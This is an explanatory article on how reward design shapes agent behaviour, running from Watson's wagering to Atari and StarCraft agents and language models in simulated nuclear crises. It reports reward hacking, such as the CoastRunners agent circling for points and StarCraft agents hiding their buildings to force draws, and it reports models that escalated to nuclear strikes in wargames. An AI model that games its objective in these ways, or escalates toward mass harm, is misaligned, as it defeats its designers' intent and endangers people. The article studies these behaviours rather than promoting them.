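Watson's earlier rules for betting on Daily Doubles were designed to extend a lead safely or catch up without dropping below important scores, but they did not account for how well Watson was doing in the category. In simulation, Watson won 61% of games with those rules. It won 64% when it used the neural network with a fixed estimate of its chance of answering correctly, and 67% when that estimate changed with its record in the category. This is a large gain for a decision that Watson made only about 1.5 to 2 times a game.

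The six-point gain comes from better estimates of the winning chances and of p. It doesn't measure the effect of changing the objective, because the old rules were also meant to win games. The opponents were simulated, so the gain against real people could be larger or smaller.

Human contestants could also gain by betting more. Tesauro and colleagues examined the last Daily Double in more than 2,200 past games. Leaders bet $2,590 on average, while the best bets in simulations averaged $5,380. Players who were behind bet $3,120 when the best bets averaged $6,970, and betting too little lowered their chance of winning by about 5 percentage points per bet. Maximising expected dollars wouldn't explain this caution, because average contestants get 64% of Daily Doubles right and would gain 28 cents on average for each extra dollar staked.

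On television, Watson also bet amounts that weren't multiples of $100, which viewers and the press discussed at length, but its objective doesn't explain the odd amounts. In the practice games, Watson had considered only multiples of $100, both to save computing time and because round scores made ties more likely, and a tie for first place counted as a win. The televised match didn't allow ties, and by then Watson's code was fast enough to check the amounts in between. IBM Research's *Watson's wagering strategies* (2011) describes an analysis of every legal bet from $5 upwards and notes that the odd amounts could make the arithmetic harder for the human players.

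Rounding these bets would usually have made almost no difference. In the practice game where Watson bet $6,700, moving $2,600 away from the best amount lowered the chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest $100 would have mattered far less. Exact amounts matter more near the end of a game, when a few dollars can decide whether a lead is safe. Board Control's *How to Evaluate Daily Double Wagering* calls models of this kind "sledgehammers, not scalpels", better suited to finding large betting errors than exact amounts. Watson's $6,700 bet was a round number, but it was far larger than most human contestants would have dared to make.

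## StarCraft II, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong: agents retrained with a different reward

Watson made a new calculation for each bet, whereas the agents in the experiments below learned to play from a reward. Researchers therefore trained new agents on the same game each time they changed the reward.

### StarCraft II: the running score and the final result

In the video game StarCraft II, two players mine minerals and gas, spend them on buildings and soldiers, and fight. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, which can take a few minutes to an hour. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the full game with two different rewards.

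One reward came only at the end of the game and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The other came at every step and was the change in Blizzard's running score, which adds up the value of a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises the score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Training a soldier leaves it unchanged, because the soldier counts for as much as the resources spent on it.

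The rest of the set-up stayed the same. The agents played on one map against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents and acted about three times a second. Any game that reached 30 minutes ended as a draw. The researchers tried three network designs, with 100 training runs per method and 600 million steps per run.

No agent learned to win a single game, but the two rewards led to different strategies. The most successful agent trained on results played as the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can fly, and learned to avoid defeat by lifting them out of the enemy's range. The easy opponent then had trouble destroying them before time ran out. The agent learned this because a draw gave it a reward of 0, while a loss gave it −1.

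Agents trained on the running score learned to leave their workers alone. The workers are already mining when the game begins, and most of these agents let them continue and built nothing. Attacking has no direct value under this reward, because destroying enemy buildings doesn't raise the player's own score and losing soldiers lowers it.

The running score doesn't fully explain this passivity, because a player who builds more workers mines faster and ends up with a higher score. Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents on a small test game that rewarded only the resources collected in a fixed time. A novice human collected 6,880 on average, while the best agents of the three designs collected between 3,351 and 3,978. Only the best of these learned to build extra workers and send them to mine. The agents in the full game were therefore playing badly even by the standard of their own reward.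 A likely reason is that an untrained agent's random clicks mostly pull workers away from the minerals, which lowers the reward at once, while building an extra worker raises it only later.

Better agents had a similar problem with the score. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes agents that could beat weaker built-in opponents. The researchers found that an agent trained on the Blizzard score might pass up a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best opportunity to win. These results come from early agents. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level in 2019.

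### Why a frequent reward can outweigh a final one

Discounting is one reason an agent may prefer small, steady rewards to a large one at the end. In this invented example, an agent can either collect 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps or collect nothing until a final reward of 100. At three actions a second, 1,000 steps last about five and a half minutes. The best choice depends on the discount factor γ:

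| Discount factor γ | Value of 0.01 at every step | Value of 100 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 6.3 | 36.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the small rewards are worth over 200 times as much as the large one. So a designer who adds a small reward for mining to a large reward for winning can end up with an agent that only mines.

The other reason is that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing about how to win until it happens to win a game. The 2018 StarCraft experiments fit this explanation: a reward for the result alone worked well at low difficulty, where a beginner can sometimes win by luck, but did relatively poorly against a level-7 opponent. Designers add more frequent rewards so that the agent can start learning before its first win, and these rewards are usually proxies.

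In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, without finishing the race. On average, it scored higher than human players. Unlike the StarCraft agents that only mined, it was very good at its stated objective, but that objective was a poor proxy for winning the race because the agent could collect points more easily than it could win.

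The game of Pong makes it easier to study whether a more frequent reward improves play. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, trained one paddle with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a DeepMind method in which a neural network takes the screen image as input and estimates the future reward of each action.

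The Pong experiment compared two rewards for scoring. One gave the agent 1 each time it scored. The other gave it 1 at every step while the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, so each point earned a series of rewards. The agents were tested for 100,000 steps after every million steps of training, from two million to nine million.

The agent with the single reward scored slightly more points per test on average, 361 against 337, but its progress was less steady. At three million steps it scored no points and conceded 1,311, because it kept its paddle in the lower part of the screen. In the last test, the agent with the more frequent reward scored more points (505 against 482) but also conceded more (385 against 289). More frequent rewards may have made training steadier, but they did not clearly make the agent better at Pong. With only one series of tests for each reward, these differences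 could be due to chance.

The same experiment shows how a reward function can promote a goal that isn't part of its definition. Muszyński and colleagues divided the screen into three regions, one behind each paddle and one between them, and set the reward in each region to 0 or 1, which gives eight possible reward functions. They then searched for the ones that worked best for three goals: scoring points, losing points and keeping the ball in play.

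When the goal was to keep the ball in play, the search selected a reward given both while the ball was between the paddles and while it was behind the opponent. Points lasted an average of 187 steps under this reward, compared with 96 for random play. Rewarding the agent only while the ball was between the paddles kept it in play just as long, but that agent scored 86 points, compared with 180 for the agent rewarded in both regions.

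When the goal was to lose, the search chose a reward that was always 0. An agent trained with that reward conceded 1,342 points per test and scored none, worse than random play, which conceded 981 and scored 64. Its reward gave it no reason to prefer any result. It lost because it had learned nothing, though someone watching might infer that it was trying to lose.

### Ms. Pac-Man: every reward cut to the same size

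In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. For a short time after eating a special pellet, the character can eat the ghosts too. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that a pellet earns 25 points and a single ghost can earn up to 1,600.

The original DQN ignored this difference. DeepMind designed it to play dozens of Atari games with the same settings. Because some games award far more points than others, DeepMind clipped the rewards, so that anything above 1 counted as 1 and anything below −1 counted as −1. In games where every reward is at least 1 point, the agent therefore maximises how often it scores rather than how much.

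Suppose that in the next few seconds Ms. Pac-Man can either eat 12 pellets, or eat 4 pellets and catch a ghost worth 800 points. The first option is worth 300 points and the second 900, so an agent trained on the true rewards should chase the ghost. Clipping changes these totals to 12 and 5, so an agent trained on clipped rewards should eat the 12 pellets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, then tested the best agent in each game over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. With clipped rewards, the Ms. Pac-Man agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, and it averaged 2,711 points. With the true rewards, it learned to hunt ghosts and averaged 4,964. A human tester scored 6,952.

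In the shooting game Time Pilot, the agent trained on the true rewards scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards, 4,870 against 8,339. The first agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The second ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor is one reason the agent trained on the true points scored fewer of them. Both agents used γ = 0.99 and chose about 15 actions a second, so a reward 12 seconds away counted for only 16% of its value. Neither agent was therefore maximising its total over a 30-minute game, and even the objective that used the true points gave little weight to what happened after the mothership.

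Removing the clipping made little difference overall across the 57 games, though it changed scores a lot in individual games. Agents trained on the true rewards did at least as well in 32 games. In Centipede the average score rose from 5,409 to 49,066, while in Star Gunner it fell from 60,142 to 589. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping often works because collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to play many Atari games.

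### Changing the reward without breaking the learner

The agents in the Atari comparison differed in more than their reward. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in proportion to its errors, and larger rewards cause larger errors. When van Hasselt and colleagues stopped clipping rewards and changed nothing else, the typical size of these adjustments varied more than a millionfold between games, so a learning rate that suited one game was far too high or too low for another.

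They therefore added a method called Pop-Art, which tracks the average and spread of the values the network is learning to predict. It uses these to rescale the values to a standard size, and corrects the network's last layer so its existing predictions stay the same. With Pop-Art, the typical adjustments varied less than a hundredfold across 95% of the games.

The Ms. Pac-Man scores of 2,711 and 4,964 therefore reflect both a different reward and a different way of learning from it. The pursuit of ghosts is easier to attribute to the reward, because clipping makes a ghost worth the same as a pellet. The agent with clipped rewards had no reason to prefer ghosts, however well it learned. In Star Gunner, where the score fell by 99%, it is much harder to tell whether the true rewards favoured another strategy or the agent failed to learn.

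Later experiments confirm that changing the reward alone can prevent an agent from learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that agents without Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the Atari games once the researchers removed reward clipping.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests this more directly on a simple game called Catch. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 can't change which policy is best, because every policy's total reward is multiplied by the same factor. Yet it reduced the average score of a standard learner called A2C from 0.993 to 0.002. With Pop-Art, A2C scored 0.996 at the larger scale. When the rewards were divided by 1,000 instead, A2C scored below 0.01 with or without Pop-Art.

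These results concern only the size of rewards, but they matter for any comparison between objectives. An agent may play differently after its reward changes because the new reward favours a different policy, or because the new reward is too large or too small for it to learn from.

### Pong: from opponents to partners

In the Atari games above, the reward depended on what one agent did in a fixed environment. When two agents learn together, a new reward also changes the behavior each agent must respond to. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by giving each paddle in Pong its own DQN.

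The player who misses the ball always receives −1. The player who scores receives a reward ρ (rho), which the researchers varied from 1 to −1:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

At ρ = 1, this is ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point of reward whoever misses, so they do best by keeping the ball in play. For each value of ρ, Tampuu and colleagues trained two agents together for 12.5 million steps, with the same networks and settings. The trained pair then played ten games, each lasting until one side reached 21 points:

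| Reward for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
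| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies averaged about 7 hits in ordinary Pong and about 655 when agents were penalized as much for scoring as for missing. These cooperative rallies varied widely in length because the agents only sometimes found a way to keep the ball going almost indefinitely. To do this, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across. Standing at the edge also protected them from the small share of random moves built into their play, because a paddle there can stray in only one direction.

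The new reward changed which shots were worth playing. A steep shot that bounces off the wall is hard to reach, so it is a good shot in ordinary Pong, where the opponent may miss it. At ρ = −1, the player who hits that shot loses a point of reward if the opponent misses. Wall bounces fell from 0.87 per hit in ordinary Pong to 0.01 at ρ = −1.

Rallies were shortest when scoring earned no reward (ρ = 0) and became very long only when ρ fell to −0.75. The payoffs may explain why. A player gets ρ + 1 more reward for scoring than for missing, while evenly matched players lose an average of (1 − ρ)/2 per point. At ρ = −0.5, that average loss is 0.75, so both would benefit from an endless rally, but each still loses 0.5 less by making the other miss. That difference falls to 0.25 at ρ = −0.75 and to zero at ρ = −1.

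The agents also learned to avoid playing. After a point, the player who scored has to press a button to serve. When scoring earned nothing or carried a penalty, another point could only bring losses, and the agents stopped choosing to serve. The game restarted only because 1% of their actions in these tests were random. With four possible actions, a random serve comes about once in 400 steps, which is close to most of the delays in the lower half of the table. As with the StarCraft agent that flew its buildings away, avoiding play may be the best policy when playing can only bring losses.

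Rally length was similar at ρ = 1 and ρ = −0.5, at about 7 and 6 hits per point, so an observer couldn't tell from it alone which reward the agents had. Serving times differed clearly, at 114 and 433 steps, and so did wall bounces.

The point at which cooperation appeared may depend on the learning algorithm as well as the payoffs. In ordinary Pong, two equally good players should expect a future reward of about 0, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues think more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. The spreads in the table come from ten games by a trained pair, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

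### Repeated dilemmas: caring about the other player's payoff

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) changed only one player's objective, whereas in Pong both agents' rewards changed together. Its main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Each player gains 1 point a round if both do this and 0 if neither does. In any single round, a player saves a point by refusing, whatever the other does.

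A player's strategy consists of the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. A player learns by trying a small random change to its strategy and keeping the change if it improves the player's objective. Payoffs are averages over a long series of rounds.

A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compared this with a fairness-minded learner that has two aims. Sometimes it keeps a change if the change raises the two players' total payoff, and sometimes if it reduces the gap between them. It chooses the total with probability:

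ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the difference between the players' payoffs, and σ (sigma) is the learner's tolerance of inequality. For this game, σ was set to 0.1. At that value, the learner always tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 points a round, and about 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3. The rest of the time, it tries to close the gap.

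McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of learners with random starting strategies. When both learners were selfish, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual refusal. When one learner was fairness-minded, most pairs ended up cooperating.

Suppose both players begin by always refusing to cooperate, and only one is fairness-minded. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. This lowers its own score and opens a gap between the two payoffs. It then favours changes that close the gap, such as cooperating less often after the partner has refused, so its cooperation comes to depend on what the partner does.

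The selfish partner can now benefit from cooperating. Suppose the fairness-minded player cooperates 90% of the time after the partner cooperates and 30% of the time after the partner refuses. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 point but raises its chance of receiving 2 points in the next round by 60 percentage points, which is worth 1.2 points. If the fairness-minded player instead cooperated 50% of the time after a refusal, the higher chance would be worth only 0.8 points, and the selfish partner would do better to refuse.

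The selfish learner begins to cooperate because a change in its partner's objective has altered the best way to pursue its own payoff. Its own objective stays the same, though an observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that the learner had started to care about the other player.

When a fairness-minded learner is paired with a selfish one, both usually end up better off than two selfish learners would, though the selfish partner always does at least as well as the fairness-minded one. The fairness-minded learner gains because its partner cooperates, and without that cooperation it would usually get close to nothing. Given enough time, a player facing a selfish partner can therefore earn more by aiming at efficiency and fairness than by aiming directly at its own payoff.

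If the players have fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, the selfish learner earns more against either kind of partner, but after about 60 chances the fairness-minded learner earns more. McAvoy and colleagues also simulated a population in which more successful ways of learning spread. When learners had enough time, the fairness-minded rule could start with one player in a thousand and take over the population.

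The reward needs to include both the total payoff and equality. A learner rewarded only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. A learner rewarded only for equality got equal but low payoffs. When the reward combined equality with the learner's own payoff instead of the total, the results were much like those of two selfish learners.

The advantage also depends on the game. The fairness-minded rule couldn't take over in games where selfish learners already reach the highest possible total payoff, although they may divide it unfairly. In other games, even two fairness-minded learners can settle on payoffs that are equal but low. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ to each game, usually by choosing the value that gave the fairness-minded learner the highest payoff against a selfish one, but they report similar results with σ fixed at 0.25.

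McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment to see whether people learn selfishly. Students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing it was a program. In both versions examined here, students would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round, and the financial incentive to cooperate was equally strong. If the student always cooperated, the generous program earned the same as the student, while the extortionate program earned much more.

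Students cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds against either program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one. Learners who cared only about money should have come to cooperate more with both programs. The difference disappeared when participants knew in advance that they were playing a computer, which suggests that they cared about fairness towards another person. This doesn't show that they learned by the fairness-minded rule in the simulations, because resentment at being exploited could produce the same choices.

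## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The agents in the last section learned from rewards that researchers could change and compare. A language model playing a wargame has no such reward during play. It was trained to continue text, and a prompt describes its country, its opponent and what is at stake. If it chooses a nuclear strike, the reason could be its training, the prompt or the rules of the game.

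A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players choose moves, and rules or umpires decide the results. Analysts use wargames to study nuclear crises because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in these games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a tournament between three models and attributes much of their behaviour to differences between the models, and probably to how their makers trained them. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the models' training text, which is full of writing about threats and resolve. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the cause may be the goals the game gives its players.

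In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel had language models act for nations in a simulation that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each model wrote up to 250 words of reasoning before acting, and another language model described the consequences at the end of each simulated day. According to Payne's summary of the study, several models tended to escalate. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

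### Payne's tournament

Payne, a professor at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while State Beta had the larger army.

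On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a signal and an action. The signal stated what the model intended to do, but the action could differ. Both players chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

The actions came from a list of 30 steps, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each step had a numerical value, but the models saw only names and descriptions. Payne hid the numbers so that the models couldn't treat the choice as a sum. Some of the steps were:

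| Hidden value | Step | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | An announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
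| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | A threat to major cities, with a demand for surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparations for a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | An attack on the capital and population centres |

At 125 and above, each action also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps higher. Only the player who had the accident knew that the extra escalation was unintended.

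Territory stood for strategic advantage in general, and a player won outright by gaining a lead of 5 points. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, the player with more territory won.

### Signals, strikes and threats

Accounts of this tournament use the figure of 95% to mean different things. In King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, it is the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. In Payne's paper, both sides reached at least nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95%. At least one side reached the level of strategic threats in 76%.

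Broken down by model, the figures differ much more:

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threats (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These are shares of 14 because a model's game against itself counts twice. The bottom row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war (1000). GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both actions to 1000.

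The figures for tactical use may also slightly overstate how often a model fired a weapon. The steps at 850 and 950 are threats, so a player who jumps straight to one of them passes 450, the threshold for tactical use, without firing. Payne reports three cases in which a model made a strategic threat without the nuclear use needed to give it full effect.

### The higher step gains territory

After each turn, the simulation gave territory to the player whose action was on the higher step, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player that kept choosing lower steps than its opponent would usually lose territory each turn until it lost the game.

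One game in which Claude played itself shows how strong this effect could be. By turn 5, State Alpha was 3.95 points behind, close to the 5-point gap that would end the game. On turn 7, Alpha made a strategic nuclear threat (850) while Beta made a lesser nuclear threat (350). Alpha won the game on that turn with a 5-point lead, a swing of nearly 9 points since turn 5.

One exception limited the value of bluffing. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, strategic threats at 850 and 950 gained only as much territory as a step at 350. The exception was meant to make threats credible only after real use, but it also gave a player who was behind a reason to use a nuclear weapon first.

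Nuclear war destroyed much of both sides' forces, and the game ended if both players chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn. But deaths didn't affect the territory score, so a player who maximised its chance of winning under these rules would treat a nuclear strike mainly as a way to gain ground.

Under the rule, a concession would usually have lost territory, which makes some of Payne's findings less surprising. No model chose any of the eight steps below 0, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The most accommodating choice was to return to the start line, which the models did 45 times, or in about 7% of their moves. Payne suggests two other explanations, that training might make models unable to concede or that they might see every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

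After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent chose a lower step on the next turn only 25% of the time, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. In this game, however, a player who backed down while its opponent stayed on a high step would widen the gap and lose more territory.

Payne also argues that GPT-5.2's defeats show that nuclear superiority is worthless without the willingness to use it. GPT-5.2 did lose while holding back, but under the scoring rule it would have lost territory whatever its opponents believed about its willingness. These games therefore can't show whether it lost because it lacked credibility or because the rule penalized choosing the lower step.

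### What the models knew about the rules

The rule could have influenced the models' choices only if they were given it or inferred it. Payne's paper does not state whether the prompts explained that the higher step gains territory. The models were given the actions and results of earlier turns, so they could have inferred the pattern from those.

The models' written responses linked territory to victory. Claude, leading by 3.98 points in one game, wrote that it was "close to total victory". GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric" in a game where it was behind. The models also had to compare each action with the move they expected from their opponent. They had to explain why a lower step was the best choice given the territorial and military balance and the risk of miscalculation, or why the risk of an equal or higher step was acceptable.

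The prompts also contained other aims. Alpha's leader was cautious and cared about credibility, avoiding war and keeping allies together. Beta's leader had a high tolerance for risk and cared about prestige, ideology and a personal legacy. Alpha was always the aggressor, and its task was to press for advantage. The models switched sides between games, and Payne found that their styles of play persisted, so these profiles alone don't explain the differences between the models.

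At least one instruction seems to be missing from the scenarios printed in the paper. In a game against itself, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" and its role as aggressor. That sentence does not appear in the printed scenario. If Claude reported its prompt accurately, the prompt put more pressure on it to act than the published scenario suggests.

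A commenter in nick238's Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?* relayed an unconfirmed complaint that one version of the prompt described nuclear options as needing careful consideration and added that they "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". This line would make a nuclear strike look like an acceptable means to a goal, without giving the models a new goal. The complaint concerns a file called v12, and Payne also uses that name for the games with deadlines. If the line was absent from the other games, it would be another difference between the two groups.

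### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Its median highest step was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its record against Claude alone went from 0–3 to 3–0, so a different mix of opponents doesn't explain the change.

Claude's highest step was typically around 850 in games both with and without deadlines. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without deadlines to 200 with them, which brought it close to the other models' averages. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell slightly.

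The scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, as Payne acknowledges:

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt warned would follow from failure | GPT-5.2's highest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | none | Allies lose confidence and may defect | 125–250 |
| Power transition | none | Continued subordination, or decline as a great power | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The other side takes all the minerals | 450–725 |
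| Standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The end of the government and of national independence | 725–1000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | Certain destruction | 950–1000 |

Two of the scenarios came close to recommending nuclear weapons. In the regime survival scenario, players read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. In the first strike scenario, they read that "success requires decisive nuclear action" and that the crisis was not about territorial gain, although territory still decided the winner. A model that launched a nuclear attack there might have been following the prompt rather than showing its own tendency to escalate.

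The stakes don't fully explain the pattern either. The stated risk in the standoff prompt was a strategic defeat, which is much less final than the end of the nation. Yet GPT-5.2 reached higher steps there than in the resource race, where the winner took everything.

Earlier rounds of the first strike scenario, in which the simulation did not enforce the deadline, allow a closer comparison. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds, even though the prompt described a pre-emptive attack as necessary for survival. It escalated when the simulation enforced the deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne gives no figures for the earlier rounds.

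A deadline can change the best move without changing the objective. In the first section's game, a player 5 points behind on the last move gambled because the safe move could no longer win. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of a resource race against Claude. It wrote that it was behind, that there were no later turns, and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose limited nuclear use and won.

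But a player who cared only about winning would have had reason to escalate earlier in the games without deadlines too, because falling 5 points behind also ended those games. An objective that counts nuclear use as a cost could explain both kinds of play. In this invented example, a win is worth 1 and using a nuclear weapon costs 0.3:

| | Chance of winning by holding back | Chance of winning with a nuclear strike | Value of holding back | Value of the strike |
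|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many turns left | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Last turn | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |

This player holds back while there is still time and strikes on the last turn. Its objective stays the same throughout, though an observer might think the deadline had turned a peaceful player into an aggressive one. A player that valued only winning would strike in both rows.

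Mistaken forecasts, rather than an unusual objective, could also explain some of GPT-5.2's restraint. On average, its opponents' actions were 43 points higher on the ladder than it predicted, while Claude's forecasts had almost no bias. If GPT-5.2 kept expecting its opponents to ease off, it would have overestimated its chance of recovering without escalation. In the example, a player whose chance is only 10% would strike if it knew this, but would hold back if it believed the chance was 40%. On the last turn, no later recovery is possible, so this error would no longer affect the choice.

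### An objective inferred from restraint

Payne writes that GPT-5.2's play without deadlines suggests "a different objective function", one that puts avoiding escalation ahead of winning. He had assumed that a rational player would seek the security of its state, with territory or power as a proxy, but notes that the code didn't make this goal explicit.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning supports his reading to some extent. In one game it wrote that its objective was to recover territory while avoiding a spiral into nuclear use. Claude, by contrast, wrote in another game that it accepted a high risk of escalation because looking weak would be a disaster. A model's explanation isn't a direct record of what caused its choice. But the reasoning could still influence the action, because the models wrote their assessments before choosing and the prompts for the final choice included them. Even so, GPT-5.2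 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

Payne suspects that the restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give the kinds they prefer. If people consistently prefer careful and diplomatic answers, the model may avoid escalation even in a game that rewards it. Based on the results with deadlines, Payne suggests that RLHF sets a high threshold for escalation rather than forbidding it. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because the training details are not public.

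Payne's paper connects RLHF mainly with GPT-5.2's restraint, although Panda and Reddie say Payne hypothesizes that RLHF makes models escalate. His explanation therefore covers why GPT-5.2 held back more than the other models, but not why the others escalated so readily.

Explaining GPT-5.2's restraint by its objective is circular if the restraint is the only evidence for that objective. An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros provides some evidence from another game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In nearly 32,000 decisions by language models, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when their opponents exploited them, while Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents. Those were earlier versions of the models, but a similar pattern in a game without nuclear weapons makes it less likely that GPT-5.2's restraint came only from the details of these scenarios.

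### Learning from books about threats

Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, are not surprised that language models escalate. The best-known books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Kahn, examine how states make threats and show resolve. Strategists have written much less about how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

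Panda and Reddie add that governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing the threat. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely become training text. A model trained on the public record could therefore learn to treat nuclear use as more normal than leaders do.

They offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it. It fits an observation from League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the state of the game. A model given a Cold War crisis and a list of steps based on Kahn's ladder might likewise continue the kind of story most common in its training data.

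The training text is a weaker explanation for why models differ. Companies don't publish full lists of their training data, but all three models were probably trained on many of the same well-known works on strategy. If so, something else must explain why GPT-5.2 held back where Claude did not, and that could be RLHF. Payne's explanation and Panda and Reddie's can therefore both be right, because the text could make escalation familiar to all the models while later training makes some of them more reluctant to choose it.

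### Three games between Red and Blue

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They tried three set-ups.

In the first set-up, the players set their own agendas. They held nuclear demonstrations but found ways to avoid war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis led to the use of nuclear weapons.

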